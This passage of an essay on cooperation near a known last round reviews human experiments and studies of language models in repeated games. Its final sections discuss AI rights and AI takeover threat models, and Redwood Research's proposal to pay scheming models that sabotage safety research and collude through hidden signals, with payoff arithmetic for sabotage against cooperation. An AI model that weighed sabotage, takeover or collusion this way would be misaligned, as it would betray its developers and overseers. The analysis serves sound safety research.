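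This is the best evidence that a known last round need not destroy cooperation, even among very experienced players, and it counts against extrapolating the early trend to zero. But the experiment used only one set of payoffs, which was fairly favourable to cooperation, and it is unclear whether 40 per cent of people would be as resilient if exploitation hurt them more. The players also knew that the experiment would last for weeks and could have guessed that they would keep meeting the same few dozen people, which may have made them hesitate to teach the others to defect.

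### An end that is not common knowledge

In all these experiments, the length of the game was common knowledge. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke removed this common knowledge in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012). They told one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five too low, without telling either whose number was correct.

Suppose the game lasts 15 rounds, and Ann sees the number 15 while Ben sees 10. Ann knows the game will last 15 or 20 rounds, and Ben knows it will last 10 or 15. As in the game where each player saw two consecutive numbers, no upper limit is common knowledge. Cooperation until the second-to-last round is therefore possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in line with Neyman's more general theorem, though defection throughout is also possible in such an equilibrium.

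Many players cooperated beyond the round they had been given. In the example, that would be Ben cooperating in round 11, when he has just learned that round 15 will be the last. Ben could do this for selfish reasons, since Ann doesn't know when the game will end and may keep cooperating for some time. But a resilient cooperator would do the same, and many people also cooperate early in games with a commonly known end. The result shows that people can cooperate in the way the theory permits, but not that they do so because they lack common knowledge of the end.

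### Playing against a machine that never forgives

Researchers usually explain departures from the theory by people's beliefs about their partner or concern for their partner. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed both factors by having people play a computer that they knew would follow grim. Participants had to pass a quiz on how the computer worked, and the screen showed its next move before each of their choices.

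After each round, these games continued with a fixed, announced probability, so they had no known last round. The payoffs put the threshold at 0.5, as in the running example, so a player who wanted the most points should always have cooperated when the probability was above it and always defected when it was below. Each participant played 24 games, four at each of six probabilities.

Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers made the best choice every time, as did 3 per cent of a later group of students who mostly played longer games. A perfect score is hard to get, because someone who chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time has only about a 9 per cent chance of getting all 48 choices right. But about nine in ten people in the first two groups made more than six mistakes.

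Participants cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. When the probability of continuing was 0.1, 10 per cent of the first student group and 26 per cent of the online workers cooperated in the first round. At 0.7, about three quarters of each group did. Participants made mistakes most often when mistakes lost them the fewest points. At 0.4, more than half of both groups cooperated at the start, although against a computer that plays grim, cooperating once and then defecting earned about 131 points on average, compared with 140 for defecting at once.

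Two other mistakes are harder to excuse. In each group, 40 to 54 per cent of people cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. Many people also started by cooperating and later defected, although the chance of another round never changed. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", because players seemed to be guessing which round would be the last and trying to exploit the computer in it. It became more common with experience, and some evidence suggests that people who did well on a test of careful reasoning did it more.

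Players facing this computer had only one best plan, so they couldn't fail to agree on an equilibrium. They also couldn't be unsure of their partner's character, and they probably didn't feel sorry for a program. The remaining explanation is that the problem itself was difficult. Duffy and colleagues propose that people work out the value of cooperating only roughly and fill the gap with habits from outside the laboratory. In support of this, patience was related to first-round cooperation only among people with low scores on the reasoning test.

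If 10 to 26 per cent of people cooperate with a machine in a game that has a 90 per cent chance of ending immediately, some cooperation with human partners in a known last round must also come from confusion or habit. A defection after mutual cooperation may be an attempt to guess the end rather than a loss of trust. But confusion is a poor explanation for Mao's resilient cooperators, who had hundreds of games in which to notice what they were losing and could describe afterwards what they were doing.

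### Strategy or conscience

The drop in cooperation in the last round doesn't show why people cooperated earlier. Ben may have been selfish all along and defected because he had nothing left to gain by cooperating. Or he may have been willing to cooperate in the last round too, but defected because he expected Ann to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to distinguish these two explanations.

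In one experiment, two players moved one after the other in each round, and the game had a fixed chance of ending after each round. Before learning whether the current round was the last, both players stated what they would do if it was and if it wasn't. The second mover gave separate answers for a first mover who cooperated and one who defected. When answering for a first mover who had cooperated, the second mover didn't have to guess what the other player would do, so fear of being exploited couldn't influence the answer.

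| Second mover's strategy | If the game continues | If this is the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defection | Defects | Defects |
| Unconditional cooperation | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Reputation building | Copies the first mover | Defects |
| Strong reciprocity | Copies the first mover | Copies the first mover |

Most of the cooperation was strategic. It came from people who returned cooperation while the game continued but would have defected on the same cooperative partner in the last round. Individuals were fairly consistent in the kind of strategy they chose, and control groups who made ordinary choices behaved much the same way, so the unusual procedure doesn't seem to have produced the result. But each of the 180 participants played only one game, so they had no chance to learn from earlier games.

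Reuben and Suetens set the chance of continuing too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium among players who are known to be selfish. For the strategic majority, cooperating to build a reputation therefore makes sense only if they believe that some partners might cooperate out of conscience, as a minority do.

Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, also found mainly strategic motives, in a different game. In each round, two players are offered a random pair of payoffs that add up to more than zero, though one may be negative. They receive the payoffs if both approve, and nothing if either vetoes. Suppose Ann would lose 2 and Ben would gain 5. She might approve because she cares about him, because he made a similar sacrifice for her earlier, or because she hopes he will make one later. People broadly made the sacrifices that selfish players looking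 ahead would make, although past kindness also affected behaviour in a subtler way. This game had no known end, so it can't show what people would sacrifice in a last round.

So prudence seems to explain most cooperation before the end, but it can't explain the cooperation that survives in the final round. The resilient cooperators in Mao's experiment gave different reasons for cooperating. Some wanted the best outcome for both players. Some spoke of fairness, or of guilt at having defected first. Others said that cooperation was the rational choice in such a long experiment, though their own earnings hardly supported this, and a few only described the rule they followed. Their partners could rely on all of them in round 10, but only the first two groups gave reasons related to what they owed the other player.

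## What language models do as a known end approaches

Researchers have also given language models the kinds of games that they give people. They describe the payoffs in a prompt, list the choices made so far and ask for the next one. If they also state the number of rounds, the prompt for the last round contains enough information to work out that defection has the higher payoff and that nobody can retaliate.

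In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which are about cooperation. These ten include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one with the same payoffs as the running example, and several games in which players pay into a shared fund or draw on a shared resource. Affonso labelled the choices with neutral letters, and the prompt gave the current round number and the total number of rounds, usually ten.

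### Three ways to end a game

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated, averaged over the cooperation games and all partners.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
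| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, slightly more than in the round before, so the approaching end made no visible difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its 61 games up to round 9, then defected in all of them in round 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people in Andreoni and Miller's experiment cooperated in the last of ten rounds.

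The 57 per cent figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes its play against programs that always defect or choose at random, and the model seldom cooperated with a partner that had just defected. So the figure doesn't mean that it betrayed 43 per cent of the partners who were cooperating with it.

| Model | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
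| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

If Claude Opus 4.6 treated round 10 like any other, and a share x of its partners had cooperated in round 9, it would cooperate in a share 0.928x + 0.045(1 − x) of last rounds. This is 57 per cent if x is about 0.59. The same calculation for round 9 gives 0.58. So the model seems to have kept playing something close to tit-for-tat until the end. This is an inference, because Affonso pools the conditional rates over all rounds, but the results for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma also suggest it. Against a program that always cooperates, Anthropic's larger models cooperated in every round, although they would have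 gained 2 by defecting in the last.

Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because the Gemini models forgive less. But the two largest models differ very little in this respect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181. A low rate of cooperation after a defection also doesn't show whether a model is playing grim or tit-for-tat, since both strategies retaliate immediately.

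The experiment has more serious limits. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim and always defecting, and played each combination of game and strategy once. Claude Opus 4.6's figures come from 72 games and pool games with different selfish solutions. In the shared-resource game, for example, selfish players stop just short of destroying the resource, so it is unclear what zero cooperation would mean there.

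The sixteen other models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other, which makes comparisons across the two groups unreliable. Affonso's main result is that overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso also found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its small one, Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggests that cooperation grows with capability. But Haiku's partners had cooperated in only 50 per cent of the previous rounds, against 72 per cent for the partners of Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that difference results from Haiku's own moves, since reciprocating partners respond to them, but part of it comes from having less cooperative partners to begin with.

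The results are also a poor guide to models released since, because cooperation rates can change a lot from one version to the next. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 per cent. These models all faced fixed strategies, so the difference in partners doesn't explain the changes.

### Defecting in the last round is only the first step

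Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. The behaviour fits the model and earns the maximum of 32 against tit-for-tat or grim. But it requires only the first step of backward induction, noticing that nothing follows round 10. Gemini 3 Pro went no further, since it cooperated as often in round 9 as in round 8.

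Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, found that GPT-5 also switched to defection in a single step. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play in all 15 pairings, including each model against itself. Every model cooperated throughout when told the game would last at least ten rounds. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played, and no other model defected.

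With the running example's payoffs, GPT-5 would score 32 against each of the other models, and they would score 27. Two copies of GPT-5 would score 28 each, compared with 30 each for two copies of any other model. Pal and his co-authors call it remarkable that the other models did not defect, because defecting in a last round gives a higher payoff whatever one believes about the partner.

These results conflict with Affonso's for Llama 3.3 70B. With partners that cooperated, the model cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' experiment but only 14 per cent of the time in Affonso's, where it cooperated more often with partners that had defected. Pal and colleagues always used the letter L for cooperation, mentioned it first, asked for a single letter with no explanation, and chose settings that made answers nearly deterministic. Affonso varied the letters and their order and sampled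 answers more randomly. Affonso's supplement suggests that the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next, although the main text says each game kept its own pair of letters. If the letter did change, a weaker model could easily have lost track of what its partner had done. Either way, Llama's cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt that produced it.

A game with more than two choices can show an earlier decline in cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Google's Gemini Pro played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In the two-firm version, a firm that produces x earns x(15 − total output). Two selfish firms produce 5 each and earn 25 each. If both produce only 3.75, each earns about 28.1.

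The agents started at an output of 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5, after one of them cut its output first. In round 9 of a game with a known end, one agent raised its output to 4.5 and earned about 30.4, while the other earned 25.3. In round 10 an agent produced 5.25, which is the best reply to 4.5. A firm that expected its rival to be equally selfish would have produced 5. So the agent seems to have responded to its rival's previous output instead of using backward induction to predict the next one.

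Yao and colleagues conclude that the weight their agents gave to each other's payoffs declined steadily as the end approached. Their example shows only a small decline in round 9 and a complete one in round 10, which is weak evidence of a steady decline. The researchers also say their agents cooperated when the prompt made clear that one firm's gain need not be the other's loss. In a companion game, the prompt even recommended signalling a wish to cooperate and punishing exploiters, so the agents did not find that strategy unaided.

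### Responding to the word "finite"

A model might also react to the kind of game it is in without reasoning from the number of rounds left. Teo (2026) tests this in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token and the other three gain 1.2 between them. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player contributes nothing in a known last round and, by backward induction, nothing in earlier rounds.

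The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length, which is the direction the theory of repeated games predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings, and Teo treats the exception as noise. The game's horizon made no difference to how much smaller models contributed. In the human experiment Teo uses for comparison, players cut their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, whereas the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

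Teo's explanation is that the model has learned to associate indefinite games with cooperation and finite games with less of it, and that it retrieves a level of cooperation rather than calculating one. When the prompt stated what the other players would contribute on average, the large model contributed roughly half a token more for each extra token from them, much as people do. But it didn't treat round 10 differently from round 3.

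This is good evidence about Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024. Teo suggests that larger models may be capable of backward induction, and cites the last-round defections in Affonso's data. Those defections show at most the first step of backward induction. Size also can't fully explain why the Qwen models didn't defect at the end, because Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, didn't either.

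### A last round that the models could not see

The first version of a study by Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun presented cooperation in round 15 of a 15-round game as a striking departure from theory. Seven models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running example and could make each other promises before choosing. That version described the game's length as random with a known upper limit, and compared the models' choices with the predictions of backward induction.

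The corrected version, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, reports that every game lasted 15 rounds but that the prompt never said so. The models saw the current round number but not how many rounds would follow. Without a known last round, they couldn't use backward induction, and cooperating could be the best choice, as in a game with no end. Their cooperation in round 15 therefore shows that they keep cooperating in an open-ended game, but it can't show what they would do if they knew the game was ending.

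The correction also removed a decline that might have looked like unravelling. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One model, Kimi K2, often used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 rounds. As originally recorded, cooperation among all seven models fell to 76 per cent. Among valid answers, it was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and still 89.5 per cent in the last five.

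Similar faults could affect any of these experiments, especially where a model appears to defect constantly. Affonso's software excluded unreadable answers instead of counting them as defections, and less than 1 per cent of answers were unreadable, so GPT-5 Nano's defections are probably real.

### When the end is only likely

In other experiments, researchers tell the models how likely the game is to stop after each round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the running example against each other and against programs such as tit-for-tat. Strategies that earned more in one phase received more places in the next. The chance of stopping was 10, 25 or 75 per cent, and only 75 per cent puts δ below grim's threshold of 0.5.

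Google's models adapted best to these changes. They exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, and in one tournament they helped drive out nearly every rival, including OpenAI's model. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even when this was disastrous for them. Claude 3 Haiku, which took part in one tournament, was the most likely to resume cooperating after either side defected. These models were small or early even by 2025 standards, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

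The models had to give a reason before each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 of these explanations and found that the models often discussed how long the game might last and what strategy the opponent was using. They argue that this reasoning guides the choices, partly because memorised answers were less useful against new opponents in games of uncertain length.

But an explanation can refer to the horizon and the opponent and still be wrong about both. In an example from Payne and Alloui-Cros, the game has a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, and a Gemini model is about to make its fourth move. Gemini's explanation cites the opponent's one cooperation and two defections, and favours defecting for short-term gain. The opponent was playing a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten, so its two defections must have been responses to Gemini's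 own in rounds 1 and 2. Returning to cooperation would have given Gemini an expected 9.3 points or so over the rest of the game, even with another retaliation likely, compared with about 5.6 for constant defection.

Pal and colleagues examined the same question without staging whole games. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, then worked out how the resulting strategy would do against any opponent. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed mainly in how they dealt with defection:

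| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4 also always returned to cooperation after both players had defected, which creates a small weakness. A partner that always defects alternates between getting 5 when Claude cooperates and 1 when Claude retaliates. This averages 3 per round, the same as steady cooperation, but the 5 comes first. If the game has a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, constant defection has an expected total of 301 and cooperation 300. At 50 per cent, the totals are 7.3 and 6. When Pal and colleagues added these probabilities to the prompt, Claude's strategy did not change.

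Llama played grim at every stated probability of stopping, which is an equilibrium even at 50 per cent, where δ is exactly at the threshold. Gemini and GPT-5 responded most sensibly to the horizon, becoming less cooperative as the chance of stopping rose, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of these probabilities.

### A cooperative value, a textbook habit or a mistake

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation something its Claude models value for its own sake. Their explanations support this, since they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, whereas the Gemini 3 models' explanations discuss trust and reputation until round 9 and strategy and defection in round 10. Affonso concedes that the Claude models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. In the last round, however, backward induction requires only its first step,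 comparing the payoffs of cooperating and defecting, so the question is whether the models make that comparison at all.

The models may also be imitating textbooks. Many textbooks use the running example's payoffs and describe the success of tit-for-tat, which Claude Opus 4.6's play closely resembles. Neutral letters do little to disguise such familiar payoffs. But textbooks cover backward induction just as often, so imitation could also explain GPT-5 Nano's constant defection. Imitation is therefore a weak explanation unless someone can predict which lesson a given model will have absorbed.

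The best evidence against a firm cooperative value comes from adding a sentence to the prompt. When Pal and his co-authors told the models to maximise their own number of points, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. When they told them to be a saint, every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally. Most of the models in the gossip experiments, whose instructions told them to care only about their own payoffs, likewise stopped helping when they knew which round was last. Claude's cooperation therefore looks more like a default, which the model follows when nobody has told it what the points are for. (Pal and colleagues tested an older Claude model than the ones that cooperated to the end in Affonso's games, and the newer ones may hold to it more firmly.)

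Extended reasoning doesn't seem to matter much, but the available comparison is a poor test. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 40 per cent without. If a model that cooperated 40 per cent of the time started defecting in the last of ten rounds, its average would fall only to 36 per cent, so the change could easily be missed in an overall rate. The larger Claude models ran without extended reasoning.

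One experiment could separate the explanations. To rule out fear of exploitation, as Reuben and Suetens did with people, the model would move second in a known last round, after seeing its partner cooperate. The prompt would say who benefits from each player's points but not what to maximise, and the researchers would then vary three things:

| Change to the last round | If the model values the partner's gain | If it imitates familiar games | If it overlooks that defection pays |
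|---|---|---|---|
| It must first work out which choice earns it more | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Defects |
| A new story and unusual payoffs disguise the game | Still cooperates | May change | Still cooperates |
| The partner's points benefit nobody | Defects | Still cooperates | Still cooperates |

A different comparison would help explain why GPT-5 Nano defects in ten-round games. If it cooperated when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, the known end would probably explain the defection. If it still defected, it may treat every round as a separate game, which is how Affonso describes it.

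### Playing a person, another model or a copy

Affonso's prompt describes the partner only as another player, and Pal's only as another agent. Both experiments include games between copies of the same model, but the copies couldn't know this. Most of the cheaper models in Affonso's study cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. This can happen without favouritism, because two reciprocators that start by cooperating will continue, while a reciprocator paired with GPT-5 Nano will soon stop cooperating.

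Telling a model who its partner is could change its choice for several reasons. The model may give weight to a person's losses but not a program's, or expect a person to be more forgiving or less predictable. If the partner is a copy, the model may reason that both will probably choose alike. Hofstadter's argument then favours cooperation if the chance of a match is above 5/7. But copies don't always match. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41 of 50 first rounds, so two copies choosing independently at that rate would differ about 30 per cent of the time.

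Changing only the description of the partner would mix these reasons together, but varying the order of moves can help separate them. In a simultaneous last round, a model that cares only about its own points might still cooperate with a copy because the copy will probably make the same choice. If the model moves second and has seen the copy cooperate, that argument no longer applies in its simple form, since defecting can't change the copy's move or make it less certain. If a model still cooperates when moving second, and does so more often with a person than with a copy, that would show that it gives more weight to the person's losses.

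## Deals between people and AI systems

People may face this problem with AI systems they have built. If training has left a system with aims its developer didn't intend, people can't be sure it would keep a bargain. The system also can't be sure that people would keep their side of it, or give its interests any weight, because its developer can retrain it, delete it and control what it reads.

### Rights that would turn conflict into trade

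Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law would push people and AI systems into a prisoner's dilemma. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as people but have different aims. The developer owns such a system and has good reason to replace it with one that serves it better. The system has good reason to prevent this, and anyone who might help the developer becomes a threat to the system. They treat people as one player and AI systems as the other. Each player can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The first number in each cell is the AI side's payoff.

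| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the running example multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack.

People could promise not to delete or retrain the system, while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's version, the system gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it gets by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. This works only if there is more than 4,000 to share, because the system needs more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no promise of this kind could work. The system may also expect people to withdraw the promise one day. Salib and Goldstein suggest modelling that day as a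 last round with the original payoffs, and they expect both sides to return to attacking.

They therefore propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A system might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing power to use as it likes. If nobody can enforce the deal, its payoffs are exactly those of the running example. If a court makes whoever breaks it pay damages, the payoffs change:

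| | People pay | People don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **AI delivers** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **AI doesn't deliver** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other does. But a contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. The small contracts can prevent an attack only indirectly, by making the other side worth more as a trading partner than as a victim. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a one-sided attack is worth.

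This argument requires only that the system return cooperation when doing so serves its goals, whether or not it is conscious or matters for its own sake.

### How long the trade has to last

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein write that cooperation emerges only if the number of exchanges has no fixed limit. But in their appendix they derive cooperation by backward induction in a game of exactly three rounds, where trade is worth 4 per round to each side and a one-sided attack is worth 10. After two rounds of trade, each side has 8. Trading again would raise that to 12, while attacking would leave the attacker with only 10, because in this model the payoff from an attack replaces the attacker's earlier earnings.

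That assumption is strange, because a system that has already used the computing power it bought doesn't lose the benefit by attacking afterwards. If attackers kept their earnings, attacking in round 3 would bring an attacker's total to 18, so both sides would attack then, and by backward induction they would attack in round 1. The appendix avoids this last-round problem only by assuming that a late attacker forfeits all earlier gains.

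Without that assumption, the prospect of future trade has to do all the work. With a discount factor of δ from one exchange to the next, trade without a fixed end is again worth 3/(1 − δ). An attack is worth 5,000, so peace requires

δ ≥ 0.9994.

If δ is purely the chance of another exchange, both sides must expect about 1,667 exchanges on average, and still expect that many however long they have been trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would merely increase the number of exchanges needed. At a δ of 0.9995 they are right, and about 3,600 exchanges are enough. At 0.999, endless trade is worth only 3,000, and no number is enough. (The payoffs are only illustrative, but the same difficulty arises whenever an attack is worth far more than a single exchange.)

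Even a long future doesn't guarantee peace, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a stag hunt. Suppose the other side will either attack immediately or never attack, and trade is worth V in total. Trading is better if the chance that the other side never attacks is at least 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Exchanges expected | Value of trade to each side | Chance of peace needed |
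|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.09 |

When trade is worth barely more than an attack, a very slight suspicion is enough to make one side attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AI systems the rights before any system is dangerous. People would give up the chance to take everything such a system produces, and such a sacrifice can reassure the other side, as in Kydd's model.

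Trade between people and AI systems will last only if people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that they might, even if an AI system were better than people at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour gains by paying a slower accountant $300, because doing them herself would lose her $500 in billing. Similarly, an AI system might pay people to maintain its machines. Whether it gains by doing so depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of chips, hiring people frees chips for more valuable work, and people don't need chips to stay alive. But people do need energy, so a system short of energy would do better without them.

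### A side that expects to become stronger

People and an AI system may both expect the system to grow much more powerful than people. The day it could win easily then acts as a last round, even though both sides will still exist afterwards. If people know the date, they know that good behaviour before it will not protect them after it, so they may attack while they still can.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better to avoid war and divide the fifth it would destroy. Now suppose that from next year the AI side's chance of winning will be 90 per cent. Fighting then would bring people only 8 per cent, and the AI side would have no need to offer them more. If people have a yearly discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 4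 times a year's total resources to them, while waiting is worth at most 1.72 times, even if the AI side lets them have everything this year. People would do better to fight now, for the same reason that players fought in Tingley's experiment. The AI side would willingly promise them better terms in later years, but nothing would force it to keep the promise.

The reply is that trade makes the total larger, so a small share of it may be worth having. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice for people only if trade makes the world more than four times as rich from next year on. That is a large increase, though a smaller shift in power would require a smaller one.

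Salib and Goldstein also argue that attacking would be clearly better only for an extremely powerful system, one that could win with almost no losses, before people could destroy what it wanted, and that had no use for human work. People can also make an attack less attractive with imperfect defences. If a shutdown system would stop half of all attacks and leave the attacker with nothing, an attack would be worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, and 834 exchanges would be worth more than attacking. People could also use a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover, which would hurt an AI system more than it would hurt people.

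The rights could speed up the shift, since a system that owns property can buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would withhold any right to self-improvement, unsupervised copying or privacy, and would make the other rights conditional on accepting monitoring. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system escape control, because the violation might do no immediate harm.

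Salib and Goldstein maintain that rights can't make conflict more likely, since without rights the two sides would fight anyway. At worst, rights would delay a conflict and let the AI side grow stronger in the meantime. This argument relies heavily on the first table. They accept that one could instead model the starting point as a stag hunt, where peace is possible without new rights. The delay could then make people worse off.

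### Paying a system that will be replaced

An AI system that exists before this shift has the opposite problem. It is too weak to take over, and it can expect its developer to replace it within months. In June 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed offering such systems a bargain, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. (A schemer is a system that hides its aims and works against its developer when it can do so safely. Redwood Research is an organisation that works on AI safety.)

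In their story, a developer starts using a scheming model in March 2028. The model sabotages safety research in small ways but never finds a good opportunity to seize power. In December the developer deploys a more capable model, which also has its own aims, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. A deal with the first model might have prevented this. The model could have shown that it was scheming, stopped its sabotage, reported security flaws and revealed any signals its copies used to collude. In return, the developer would have given money to a foundation whose trustees had to advance the model's interests.

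The first model has little time before it is replaced, but it may care about what happens afterward. It could hope that its successor will share its aims or reward it for its help, or it could try to influence the successor's training. Redwood Research considers all three unlikely to work. A model that cares mainly about itself can't expect its successor to care about it too, and it can't negotiate with a successor that doesn't exist yet. If the developer couldn't give a model the intended aims, the first model will probably find it even harder to shape its successor's aims, since it has to work in secret.

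People, by contrast, already exist and can bargain with an AI system. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future if it refuses a deal. With its help, the chance that people stay in control rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and they promise it 5 per cent of all resources if they do. If the system trusts the promise completely, it can expect 4 per cent of resources on average, so it should accept as long as it thinks the chance of payment is above one quarter. People's expected share rises from 60 to 76 per cent. A system with an even chance of taking over would want more than 62 per cent of all resources, even if it trusted people completely, so the proposal concentrates on early systems.

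An AI system that cared about its own comfort, or about animal welfare, might accept a very small offer. According to a comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, the case for such offers is extremely strong because they would take only a tiny share of future resources.

The foundation will outlast the system, so it can still pay after the system is gone. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for examining the system's motives and could use stored records to check whether it had kept its side of the deal. This resembles the joint deposit that let Ann and Ben cooperate in all ten rounds, except that the system has to trust someone else to hold the deposit.

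To put this in the running example, suppose a system is in its last round and people are going to cooperate. It gains 2 by secret sabotage. Let P be the promised payment, c the chance that people pay an honest system, and d the chance that a later investigation detects sabotage. Cooperating is worth 3 + cP and sabotage is worth 5 + c(1 − d)P, so the system cooperates if

P ≥ 2/(cd).

| Chance that people pay | Chance of detecting sabotage | Smallest payment that works |
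|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 |

If an AI system gives a later payment half the weight of an immediate one, the later payment must be twice as large to be worth the same to the system. Escrow delays payment, so it is close to useless for a very impatient system.

### Why a system should believe the offer

People can make up for an AI system's doubt with a larger payment, but only up to a point, because an implausibly generous offer is itself suspicious. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden attributes the difficulty to people's control over what AI systems see. Unlike a person, who can ask others about an offer, a system has to judge it from text that its developer may have invented.

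Developers often do invent such text. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing how they behave. These lies are useful, but they mean that real offers must include a larger payment. If nine promises in ten were fictions written for a test, and the system couldn't tell which, c could be at most 0.1 and the payment would have to be at least 25.

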